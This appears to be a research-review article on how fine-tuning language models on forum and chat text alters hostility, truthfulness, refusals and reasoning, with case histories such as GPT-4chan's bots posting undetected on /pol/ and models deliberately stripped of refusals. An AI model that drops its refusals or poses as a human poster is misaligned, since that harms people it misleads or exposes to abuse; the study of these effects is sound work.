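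Classifiers also miss hostility that depends on context. A reply that says only "exactly" is harmless on its own but insulting under a racist comment. In Baheti and colleagues' data, human labellers judged 90.7% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment to be offensive themselves. The percentages from Hawkins and colleagues and from Nudo and colleagues aren't comparable, because their classifiers define hostility differently. The first detects abuse of groups, so it may miss a purely personal insult, while the second counts any rude comment likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

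Using the same classifier on both sides doesn't make its errors cancel in $A$. Suppose members are hostile in 2% of replies and a model in 4%, so that $A$ is 2. A classifier that catches 80% of hostile replies and wrongly flags 3% of civil ones would report 4.5% and 6.1%, and $A$ would appear to be 1.3. False alarms pull the ratio toward 1 when they are equally common on both sides. If the model uses identity words more often than the members do, it gets more false alarms than they do, and the ratio can rise above its true value instead. A tester can correct for this by having people who know the community label a few hundred replies from each side. If the classifier catches a share $d$ of the hostile replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the civil ones, the true rate is

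$$h = \frac{h_{\text{measured}} - f}{d - f}$$

The tester should estimate $d$ and $f$ separately for the model and the members, because the classifier may make different mistakes on each.

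## Effects on truthfulness, refusals and general ability

Fine-tuning on a forum can also change how a model behaves on matters unrelated to the forum. It may answer factual questions less accurately, agree to requests it used to decline, or lose track of long documents. To find the community's share of such a change, a tester needs scores from three models: the original ($s_0$), one fine-tuned on the community corpus ($s_c$), and one fine-tuned on an equal amount of text from many other sources ($s_m$). The change then splits into two parts:

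$$s_c - s_0 = (s_m - s_0) + (s_c - s_m)$$

The difference $s_m - s_0$ is the effect of fine-tuning with text of this general kind, and $s_c - s_m$ is the additional effect of the particular community's text.

### Truthfulness after training on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like site where AI agents write almost everything. For *The Moltbook Files*, researchers collected 232,000 posts from the site's first twelve days, in January and February 2026. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these posts at three strengths. As a control, they trained the same model in the same way on an equal number of Reddit posts.

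TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens to somebody who eats watermelon seeds. In the multiple-choice version below, each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the answer to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice. Random guessing gets 22.6% right. The models also answered open-ended questions from research on emergent misalignment, each question ten times, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 100 for alignment and coherence. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

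| Training | TruthfulQA | Alignment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.6% | 93.1 ± 3.7 | 99.4 ± 1.2 |
| Moltbook, low | 23.1% | 90.6 ± 3.9 | 96.9 ± 2.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2% | 80.0 ± 15.3 | 88.8 ± 11.4 |
| Moltbook, high | 18.7% | 92.5 ± 6.6 | 94.4 ± 4.3 |
| Reddit, low | 20.9% | 92.5 ± 4.1 | 98.8 ± 1.6 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3% | 75.0 ± 16.8 | 89.4 ± 21.5 |
| Reddit, high | 21.4% | 86.9 ± 2.6 | 90.0 ± 11.4 |

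At the high setting, training on Moltbook lowered truthfulness by 17.9 points, and training on Reddit lowered it by 15.2. Something peculiar to the agents' writing could account for the 2.7-point difference. At the low setting, however, the Reddit model scored 2.2 points below the Moltbook model. With 817 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the experiment provides no good evidence that agents' posts lower truthfulness more than people's posts do.

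The control makes it unlikely that the drop came from a model learning from other machines. Hostility is also an unlikely cause, because a classifier found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 Moltbook posts.

The cause of the 15-point drop common to both corpora is unknown. It could be informal language, or training on posts instead of answers to questions. It could also be the training settings, in which case training on encyclopedia articles might have had the same effect. The researchers matched the corpora by number of posts, so one may have contained more text than the other. They also used only one original model, one judge and one test of truthfulness.

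The evidence on alignment is weaker. *The Moltbook Files* reports a consistent decline, but scores fell sharply only at the medium setting, where the intervals are wide enough to overlap the original model's. At the high setting, the Moltbook model scored almost the same as the original. The Reddit model scored 86.9, and its interval barely touches the original's.

The training settings may explain the dip in the middle. The high setting has the largest adapter and the most passes over the data, but half the learning rate of the other two. This variant of LoRA also multiplies the adapter's contribution by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a number the trainer chooses. This multiplier is 8 at the low and high settings and 11.3 at the medium one. Judged by learning rate and multiplier together, the medium setting altered the model most strongly.

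### GPT-4chan's TruthfulQA score

GPT-4chan appears to show the opposite effect. Kilcher's documentation page, *GPT-4chan*, reports that on TruthfulQA the model significantly outperforms GPT-3 and GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model it started from. But it scored 22.5% on the multiple-choice version, almost exactly what guessing would achieve.

GPT-J and GPT-3 scored below that level. A model that has learned people's misconceptions gives them a higher probability than the truth, and in the test's original trials larger models did worse than smaller ones. Now suppose that fine-tuning disrupts what a model has learned, so that a share $\lambda$ of its choices becomes random. Its accuracy changes from $a$ to

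$$a' = (1-\lambda)\,a + 0.226\,\lambda$$

Making some choices at random raises any score that starts below 22.6% and lowers any that starts above it. A model that starts at 20% and makes half its choices at random rises to 21.3%. Qwen2.5 started at 36.6%, and making 96% of its choices at random ($\lambda$ = 0.96) would account for its fall to 23.1% after the lightest Moltbook training. GPT-4chan's rise and Qwen's fall can therefore have the same cause.

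The online magazine The Gradient (2022) explained GPT-4chan's result this way, and argued that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score even more. The formula doesn't fully explain the 18.7% score after the heaviest Moltbook training, which is about 2.7 standard errors below guessing. That model may have learned to favour false answers, or just answers with a certain wording.

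GPT-4chan also did better than the other models on the version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers. An answer there counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a refusal, an expression of doubt and an irrelevant truth all pass. Kilcher described posts on the board as full of "deep distrust of any information whatsoever", and a model that reproduces this distrust has an advantage on questions chosen because the common belief is wrong. Asked whether reading in dim light ruins the eyes, it might answer that you can't trust anything you hear about health, which asserts nothing false about eyes. It might give the same answer when asked whether smoking causes cancer, but TruthfulQA has few questions that would catch this kind of error. A test of general honesty would also need questions where the common belief is right, and would have to penalise answers that cast doubt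 on it.

The scores can't show whether GPT-4chan's distrust helped or whether its answers were off the subject. A version of GPT-3 graded the answers, and it may have been unreliable on text in the style of 4chan. Kilcher's page warns readers not to treat the output as correct or truthful. Kilcher later argued that the point had been to expose a flaw in the test. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes the video about the model as a critique of TruthfulQA, but The Gradient knew of no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way.

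### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They gave two models 330 harmful instructions before and after one pass of training on everyday requests and answers, and GPT-4 rated the harm in each response from 1 to 5. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Dolly, the dataset that Hawkins and colleagues later used, had a slightly smaller effect.

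Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful might make it less likely to refuse requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra passes over the data did not necessarily.

Newer models have the same weakness, but it depends heavily on the training data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training adapters on 1,600 examples from Alpaca caused a rise this large in all 21 runs on the seven main models, and training on Dolly caused one in 18 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly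 left refusals intact, although the mathematics problems raised OLMo 2's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

Chance also had a large effect. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, and compliance differed between runs by a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 after adapter training on a set of mathematics problems, whereas the same model's refusals remained intact when Cao and colleagues trained it on those problems.

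The starting model and the training method matter too. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 235 versions of four models on harmless conversations. Llama 3's safety stayed comparatively stable, while Gemma's declined most steeply. LoRA generally reduced safety less than methods that train a few artificial tokens to place before every prompt. LoRA was also used for 48,007 of the 49,982 adapters whose settings they retrieved from Hugging Face.

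Cao and colleagues tested whether the models had forgotten which requests are harmful. For each original model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart it placed the two kinds of request:

$$d' = \frac{\bar z_{\text{harmful}} - \bar z_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

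Here $\bar z$ is the probe's average score for each kind of request, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores. At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97% of the original separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the other models. The models evidently still represented harmful requests as harmful, but this no longer led as reliably to a refusal. However, a probe shows what information the activations contain, and the model may not use it.

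Although none of these datasets came from a forum, a forum archive split into posts and replies resembles Alpaca and Dolly because one person asks for help and another gives it. Fine-tuning on such an archive could weaken refusals even if the forum's members never discussed anything harmful. A tester who suspects this happened to the harm-reduction model can train another model on the bicycle forum and compare their refusals.

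### Reasoning after training on tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether low-quality social media text damages a model's general abilities. They defined junk as tweets shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control tweets were longer than 100 tokens and had received no response. Both sets contained 1.22 million tokens. They trained each model for three passes over one of the sets, then briefly instruction-tuned it on Alpaca. They gave the original model, used for comparison, the same instruction tuning.

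| Model and test | Original | Control tweets | Junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, finding facts in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science questions | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, finding facts in long texts | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, risk on harmful requests | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 |

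Llama's score on science questions fell by 20 points after training on junk. The control tweets account for 5 points of the drop, and the other 15 are specific to short, popular tweets. Qwen lost less than 5 points in all, so the size of the effect depends greatly on the model. Llama's high starting risk is probably due to the Alpaca training, which weakened refusals in the experiments above.

Xing and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort tweets by quality instead of length and popularity. Training on the better tweets raised Llama's risk score from 61.4 to 83.8, and training on the worse ones raised it to 84.4. Almost all of the loss of safety therefore came from training on tweets of either quality. Someone who compared only the junk-trained model with the original would have wrongly attributed the loss to the tweets' low quality.

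Most of Llama's wrong answers on the science questions came with no reasoning. A model trained on very short texts might be expected to write less before answering, so "brain rot" is a misleading name for much of what happened. But some of the damage was hard to reverse. Even after further training on 50,000 instruction examples, with almost five times as many tokens as the junk data, the model scored 17.3 points below the original on science questions.

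When Xing and colleagues selected tweets by popularity alone, Llama scored 16.6 points lower on science after training on the popular set than on the unpopular one. Selecting by length alone produced a gap of 10.0 points. An amateur who keeps only the messages with the most reactions, as Slow Data did, may therefore be choosing text that does more damage to the model's reasoning. But Xing and colleagues updated every parameter and trained on isolated tweets, so the effect on an adapter trained on conversations could be quite different.

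### Harmless data that registers as misalignment

A model can score as misaligned even after training on text that is strange but harmless. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on two such datasets. One had 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, and the other had 200 ordinary questions with correct answers that mentioned excrement. On open-ended questions of the kind used for Moltbook, 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.52% of the second's counted as misaligned. Another group had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code.

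By the same cut-offs, the models that Vetter and colleagues trained on good professional advice almost never gave misaligned answers. The comparison is loose because the models and training set-up were different, but it suggests that unusual content may be enough to raise the rate. Most forums are full of unusual content, such as slang, in-jokes and peculiar opinions, so finding that 5% of a forum model's answers count as misaligned wouldn't show that the forum's members were malicious.

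The misalignment rate also depends on the judge model and the scoring rule. Gupta and colleagues had two judge models score the same answers from the model with unpopular tastes, and one classed 3.72% as misaligned while the other classed 8.02%. For a model that another group had trained on legal advice, the rate was 26.87% if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, gave 32.71% under either rule. As with toxicity scores, rates are comparable only when the same judge applies the same rules.

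### Controls for a sound test

The original model should go through any extra step that the fine-tuned model did, such as the round of instruction tuning in Xing and colleagues' study, before the two are compared on the same tests. Gupta and colleagues recommend measuring general ability before and after training, because a confused model can look misaligned.

The control corpus should mix text from many communities and match the forum's archive in number of both posts and tokens. Ghaffari and colleagues' adapter for all groups pooled is close to such a control. Testing their adapters on TruthfulQA and a set of harmful requests would show whether any one group made the model less truthful or more compliant than the mixture did. TruthfulQA's designers recommend written answers over multiple choice.

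Both corpora also need the same format. If the forum's threads become question-and-answer pairs while the control stays as running text, a difference in refusals could come from the format. The roles, the system prompts and the part of each example that counts toward the loss should match.

Suppose the original model declines 95% of harmful requests, a model trained on the mixture declines 70%, and the bicycle model declines 66%. Only 4 of the 29 lost points are due to the bicycle forum. A test with 100 requests is too small to detect that difference reliably, and detecting it four times out of five would take about 2,100 requests per model. Even 2,100 would not be enough with one training run per corpus, since changing only the random seed moved compliance by up to 26 points in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The tester would have to train on each corpus several times and compare the averages.

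## Documented cases, 2019 to 2026

For most models trained on a single community, the only public account is a page written by the model's maker. Journalists or researchers examined a few of these models, and even fewer have test results published by their makers.

### Reddit bots and extremist texts

In 2019 a Reddit user opened r/SubSimulatorGPT2, a forum where bots imitating other subreddits wrote every post and comment. According to the maker's explanation, *What is this?*, each bot ran on its own copy of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, fine-tuned on one subreddit's posts and up to about 500,000 of its comments. Labels in the text marked where each comment began and which post or comment it answered. The number of imitated subreddits grew to 130, and a new thread appeared every 20 to 30 minutes.

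In most threads one subreddit's model wrote everything, but in others the program picked a subreddit at random for each comment. These mixed threads came close to an experiment, because the models had started from the same weights and were replying to the same post. Consistent differences between their replies must therefore have come from the training text. Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) describes one mixed thread, in which the r/adviceanimals bot complained that its wife had forced it to cut warehouse workers' Christmas bonuses. The r/atheism bot answered with a rant against Donald Trump, the r/boardgames bot was supportive, and the r/Mexico bot replied in Spanish. Janelle Shane, who writes about machine learning, noticed that the bots also kept trying to ban each other's posts. They had probably learned this from moderators' notices,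 as had the WallStreetBets model that Wald and Pfahler trained.

People shared these threads because they were funny, so they aren't a fair sample. The maker published no scores, and the account gives no way to distinguish a subreddit's norms from its favourite subjects or its language.

In January 2020 the maker replaced the separate models with a single 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained on all the subreddits together. The prompt then presumably had to indicate which community to imitate, which is closer to role-play than to absorption. A later framework for similar bots, *ssi-bot*, added a classifier to catch toxic output. According to a warning in its documentation, Reddit has banned bots built with it, along with their owners' main accounts.

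Also in 2019, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied the same technique as a security risk. The center worked with OpenAI, GPT-2's developer, and fine-tuned the model on texts from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism). The models could write propaganda for each, and automatic detectors were not very accurate at recognising it. Because the researchers chose texts by ideology rather than by forum, the work shows that a small model can learn a doctrine but has little bearing on whether a model learns how members of a community treat one another.

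### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. Its creator, Nick Walton, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on about 30 MB of stories from chooseyourstory.com, where amateurs publish branching fiction. The game came out in December 2019 and had 100,000 players within the month. Walton's company, Latitude, moved it to OpenAI's closed GPT-3 in July 2020.

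Players noticed that the same few characters kept appearing in unrelated adventures. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about fiction, names Count Grey, Kyros and creatures called svelks, and reports that their appearances became a running joke that Latitude acknowledged. The model had memorised them from its training stories and could reproduce them well outside their original context, even when a player had asked for a space adventure.

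The game also produced sexual content that players hadn't asked for. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), some players complained soon after launch, and Walton acknowledged the problem within days. Players also noticed in the early months that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. In 2021 OpenAI found that some players were deliberately prompting for such scenes and told Latitude to stop them. Latitude then banned players it held responsible.

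In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude admits that players found unsafe material in its fine-tuning data and that it should have screened the data better. It removed the material and trained a new model, but that model still generated unsafe content. On further review, Latitude concluded that OpenAI's original model had also learned from such material. As a result, Latitude had banned some players for text they didn't write.

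Retraining without the suspect text is a rough version of the control that most of these cases lack. If Latitude's account is right, the fiction site contributed to the problem but wasn't its only source. Latitude gave no rates for the two models, so the size of that contribution is unknown.

The only figure from outside the company comes from a player who discovered a security flaw, downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021, and searched a sample of 188,000 for sexually explicit words. About 31% contained at least one. Players and the model had written those adventures together, and many players wanted erotic stories, so the figure doesn't show how often the model introduced sexual content.

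### GPT-4chan

Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist and antisemitic posts are common. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) quotes Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, who pointed out that GPT-3's restrictions would have prevented anyone from building such a bot with it.

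The training data was a previously published archive, *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, of 134.5 million posts from 2016 to 2019. Accounts of its size differ because some count threads. Vice gives 3.3 million threads, or about 41 posts each. Vee gives over 134 million posts in one place and over 3.5 million in another. The smaller figure is probably a mix-up with the three and a half years the archive covers. Kilcher made one training pass over the data.

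The project took about three months. According to The Gradient, which read the public messages on Kilcher's chat server, the original plan was to write a paper about releasing the model on 4chan as a kind of Turing test. Kilcher abandoned the paper but went ahead with the bots.

Nine of Kilcher's bots wrote about 15,000 posts on /pol/ in 24 hours, an average of about one post per bot every 52 seconds. Kilcher said they wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. After users worked out what was happening, Kilcher adjusted the bots and ran them again. The two runs produced over 30,000 posts in a few days.

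Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* gives a figure of only 1,500 posts a day, most likely because the magazine dropped a zero. The archive's 134.5 million posts over three and a half years average about 105,000 a day. If traffic was similar in 2022, an extra 15,000 posts a day would have made up 12.5% of the total, in line with Kilcher's claim, while an extra 1,500 would have made up 1.4%.

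Human users were confused at first. Members of /pol/ often suspect that government agents are posting among them, so they had to rule out that explanation too. They identified the bots mainly by how much they posted. Kilcher told The Verge that users had wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was posting in every thread and making "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves". The delay in identifying the bots is weak evidence that the model wrote like a member, because readers of an anonymous board have no profile or history to check and most of them weren't looking for a machine.

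People outside 4chan tried the model through a public website and a demonstration on its Hugging Face page. Cramer ran four trials with harmless tweets as prompts. In the first, one reply was a single racial slur. In the third, the model turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. A viewer of Kilcher's video reported that the prompt "hi" produced a rant about illegal immigrants.

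None of these prompts named 4chan or asked for abuse, and each began a new exchange, so they meet two of the tests for norm absorption. It is doubtful that they meet the test of new topics, because /pol/ had certainly discussed climate change. There were also few trials, and people were more likely to report shocking results. Nobody reported trying the same prompts on the original GPT-J, the obvious comparison.

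Kilcher described the bots as "by far the mildest, most timid content" on 4chan and said it was hard to make the model attack a chosen target. The only public support for either claim is his own word. He logged the bots' exchanges with users and offered the logs to AI researchers who asked, and a researcher could use them to calculate the amplification factor. The published accounts give the number of posts but not how hostile they were. The only other public measurements are scores on standard tests, including the TruthfulQA result, which reflected random guessing more than honesty.

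On June 3, 2022, Kilcher released the model's weights, code for running it on a server, and a video about the project, but not the code for the bots. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face about how to release the weights. A Hugging Face employee later wrote that gating wasn't ready and that the company probably should have asked for a delay.

Researchers soon objected to the experiment and the release. In the discussion on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, Kilcher argued that the hub was only a place to store the model and had nothing to do with the bots. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the company didn't support the training or the experiments. AI Business's *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* also quotes him as saying that the company would probably have discouraged the experiment if Kilcher had asked. This is consistent with the earlier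 contact if Kilcher had asked about hosting the weights and not about the bots.

Hugging Face then restricted the model in stages:

1. It switched off the demonstration on the page but left the weights available, because the documentation and the video had warned about the model's limitations.
2. It gated the model, using a feature that it had hurried to finish for this case.
3. It blocked all downloads and put a notice on the page explaining that access was disabled.

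According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever*, downloads were already blocked while the company tried to devise the gate, so the second stage may have been very short, or no one may have gained access during it.

By then people had downloaded Kilcher's model more than 1,400 times, though AI Business says only "over 1,000". Several people uploaded copies elsewhere and posted links on Twitter, Reddit, Hacker News and Kilcher's own server. After Hugging Face shut down the model, the documentation for text-generation-webui, a program for running models at home, explained where to find copies and which version to choose. People looking for the model could therefore still get it, though others were less likely to come across it by accident.

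### Later models trained on 4chan

According to v2ray's *GPT4chan Series Release*, nobody released a serious successor to Kilcher's model for more than two years. In early 2025 v2ray, an amateur developer, released two models. v2ray liked 4chan as a source because it has coherent replies and good topics, and thought it would be fun to get instant replies from an imitation of the site without visiting it. The training posts are mostly from 2023 and exclude /pol/, the board Kilcher used. The name GPT4chan therefore refers to models trained on two quite different corpora, and the output of v2ray's models can't be used as evidence about /pol/.

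| Model | Starting model | Text from 4chan | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan (2022) | GPT-J 6B | /pol/, 2016 to 2019 | Standard tests |
| GPT4chan 8B and 24B (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B | Other boards, mostly 2023 | None |
| Yotsuba 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | /pol/, 2016 to 2019 | 14 standard tests |
| Assistant_Pepe 8B (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B variant with refusals removed | Unspecified, in a mixture | Maker's rating |
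| Assistant_Pepe 70B (2026) | Llama 3.1 70B | Unspecified, in a mixture | UGI leaderboard |
| Assistant_Pepe 32B (2026) | Qwen3 32B | Unspecified, in a mixture | UGI leaderboard, maker's rating |

Such a project can be small, as the larger of v2ray's models shows. In *GPT4chan 24B*, v2ray reports training an adapter for 4,000 steps of 64 examples each, or about five passes over the data. That implies roughly 51,000 examples, compared with the 3.3 million threads in Kilcher's archive.

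Each example starts with the short name of a board and continues with numbered posts. Anyone who uses the model as intended therefore names the community in every prompt, which amounts to asking the model to imitate it. v2ray published no test of prompts that leave out the board's name. The terms of use are mostly a joke, in which users agree to donate their souls, but the release post advises people to moderate the output before putting it online.

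Other hobbyists then built on v2ray's data. *GPT4chan 8B sft ultrachat* was trained on a mixture of the 4chan posts and ordinary assistant conversations, in the assistant's format. Its page shows a sample in which a user asks it to continue a joke version of the Fibonacci sequence. The model replies in the form of a 4chan post, quoting the request word by word and asking what it means, then repeats the same questions over and over. The assistant had adopted a 4chan poster's layout and contempt for the question, but it was close to incoherent.

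Yotsuba is the most carefully documented of the successors. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* presents it as an improved version of Kilcher's idea, trained on more than 2 million threads from a cleaned copy of the same archive. Many /pol/ threads discuss an image that the text archive doesn't contain. The developers kept those threads to have more data, but suspect that training on them without the images made the output less coherent.

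They tested the original and the fine-tuned model with the same software. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.25 | 72.44 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.83 | 75.89 |
| Harder mathematics (Minerva) | 36.30 | 27.78 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 56.33 | 48.54 |
| Preference for stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 66.49 | 68.87 |
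| Everyday moral judgements (ETHICS) | 63.45 | 64.68 |

This version of TruthfulQA measures the total probability a model gives to all the true answers, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the Moltbook study. frzr-labs attribute the drop of almost 8 points to conspiracy theories and satire on the board. But the score for harder mathematics fell even more, and conspiracy theories can't easily explain that. General damage from training on forum posts could account for both drops, as it could for the similar losses the Moltbook researchers found with Reddit text. frzr-labs trained no control model, so their explanation remains a guess.

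The stereotype result is more surprising. CrowS-Pairs gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, and counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical one. A model with no preference would score 50%. After training on millions of threads from /pol/, one of the most openly racist boards on the web, the score rose by only 2.4 points. The test may understate how much the training affected the model's prejudices, because they may depend heavily on the format of a /pol/ thread, and the test sentences look nothing like one. The makers report that the model consistently reproduces the board's tone, slang and topics when it writes threads. None of the 14 tests measured hostility in text that the model wrote itself.

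frzr-labs give the weights only to researchers, institutions and safety teams that they can verify, though a website lets people try the model. They also forbid users to show its output to anyone who hasn't agreed to see it.

The Assistant_Pepe models, by a developer called SicariusSicariiStuff, are instead meant to be useful assistants that also excel at "shitposting", or writing deliberately absurd and provocative posts. They are named after Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character popular on 4chan. *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026), by Featherless, a company that hosts the model, describes it as insulting users for perceived foolishness while still writing working code, and rates it 8.8 out of 10 for lack of censorship.

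That rating can't be attributed to 4chan's text, because the 8B model started from a version of Llama 3.1 that the same developer had altered to remove its refusals (Featherless, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B-UltraLong-1M-Instruct_Abliterated*, 2026). The altered model would have answered most requests before it was trained on any 4chan posts. Measuring what the posts added would require testing the altered model on the same requests with and without the later training.

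The 32-billion-parameter version is a better case because it started from the ordinary Qwen3. On its page, *Assistant_Pepe_32B*, its maker rates it 7.5 out of 10 for lack of censorship. The training text may not be responsible, since fine-tuning on harmless everyday requests often weakens refusals. The maker also claims that the persona is "baked into the weights" and needs no system prompt. If so, the model meets the third test for absorption, but the only evidence offered is sample conversations. The maker also describes adding a negativity bias on purpose, so the rudeness is at least partly a design choice. The pages don't give the share of the data that came from 4chan.

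*Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), a copy of the original page for the 70-billion-parameter version, reports that the model ranked first among models of its size on UGI, a leaderboard that rewards knowledge and willingness to answer controversial questions. On the leaderboard's measure of general intelligence, it scored 35.25, compared with 30.87 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The maker takes this as support for the idea that 4chan data improves a model. The score is more reliable than any other result in the series because an outside group measured it. The evidence that 4chan data caused the improvement is much weaker, because the maker didn't train another copy on different informal text for comparison.

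The page also reports that the model answered two trick questions correctly on its first try, including one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The maker's 32B model, trained on the same data, never got both right. If the data alone had taught this kind of reasoning, both models should have shown some of it. With only two questions, chance is as plausible as any other explanation.

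### Chat logs and small groups

Private group chats are harder to study than public forums because hardly anyone outside the group can judge the imitation. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, drew attention to an early example in April of that year. In *Replacing my best friends with an LLM*, Miller describes fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA model on 488,000 messages that six college friends had exchanged over seven years.

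In a sample of the training data, every example began with an instruction telling the model that the friends talk with no filter and are encouraged to curse or be extremely rude. Miller had evidently written down the group's norms and then trained the model to follow them when told to. The result is therefore weak evidence about absorption, since a rude reply could come from the messages, the instruction, or both.

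Slow Data trained its bot, called Zizou, without such an instruction, on jokes that friends had reacted to on the chat service Discord. Slow Data tried four smaller models first. About 80% of their answers were unrelated to the question, and perhaps five of some 500 messages worked as jokes. The 8-billion-parameter version did much better, and Slow Data ran it until the money for hosting ran out. The only evidence that it was funny is the maker's opinion, although the friends' reactions to the bot's messages would have been easy to collect. Applying the threshold used to select the training data to those reactions could have shown how the bot's jokes compared with a typical member's.

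taskylizard put a bot trained on one person's Discord messages onto a server in August 2025. It ran on Llama 3.1 and replied only when somebody mentioned it or answered it, with the names of the people in the conversation included in the prompt. The maker reports that it "actually sounds like me" and shows a screenshot. A blind test, in which friends tried to tell the bot's replies from real ones, would have been cheap.

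A more recent model, described on the hosting site FriendliAI, imitates short, slang-heavy Telegram-style conversations. Its maker trained an adapter on private chats, some rap-style lyrics, and text written or revised by a model. As with Assistant_Pepe 8B, the starting model had already lost its refusals. The maker also mentions leaving out examples that earlier versions had produced. Such small projects can thus contain the feedback loop that Taori and Hashimoto studied.

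In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Luda is the best-known case of a chatbot built on private messages, though its weights were not open. Scatter Lab had trained it on messages that people had submitted to another of its apps, which analysed couples' conversations. Luda made hostile remarks about lesbians and other minorities, and Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined the company for its use of the messages. Many of Luda's replies were quoted from a store of real messages. Because Scatter Lab controlled the only copy, it could end all use of Luda by switching it off, which Hugging Face could not do with GPT-4chan.

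### An assistant trained on a community's notes

IrregularChat's assistant is the least sensational case and one of the best tested. Its makers wanted a model with the same knowledge as their members. They trained the first version on wiki pages, manuals, news summaries and other curated material, with very little conversation. About 60% of the examples were requests to summarize a named article, 29% were questions about what a document contained, and only 2.7% were questions of the form "What is X?".

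Members soon noticed that the assistant answered their questions no better than the original Gemma 4. The team fixed several errors in the training program, rewrote the data as more natural questions, and trained three more versions. They then asked each version and the original model 25 questions based on the community's wiki. A program scored every answer from 0 to 3 by looking for relevant terms.

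| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma 4 | 2.88 |
| Improved training, old data | 2.76 |
| Improved training, new data | 2.80 |
| Same data, eight passes and a stronger adapter | 2.84 |

None of the fine-tuned versions beat the original, and the differences are too small to mean much with 25 questions. IrregularChat also points out that the scoring was flawed. Gemma's training had already given it a lot of information about radio equipment and computer security, so a fluent general answer could contain the right terms without anything specific to the community.

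One question, about how members log in to the community's own services, avoided this problem. The right answer is a program called Authentik, which no version mentioned. The version trained for eight passes invented a login system, with sample code and a false web address. The team concluded that this version was the worst choice for answering questions, even though its answers looked the most like the wiki.

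When a search program added relevant wiki pages to the prompt, both the original model and the fine-tuned version tested gave the right answer. The fine-tuned version also used more of the expected terms than the original, by 8 to 10 percentage points. The team's explanation is that training had taught it the wiki's style of headings, lists and practical steps, which helped it use the pages.

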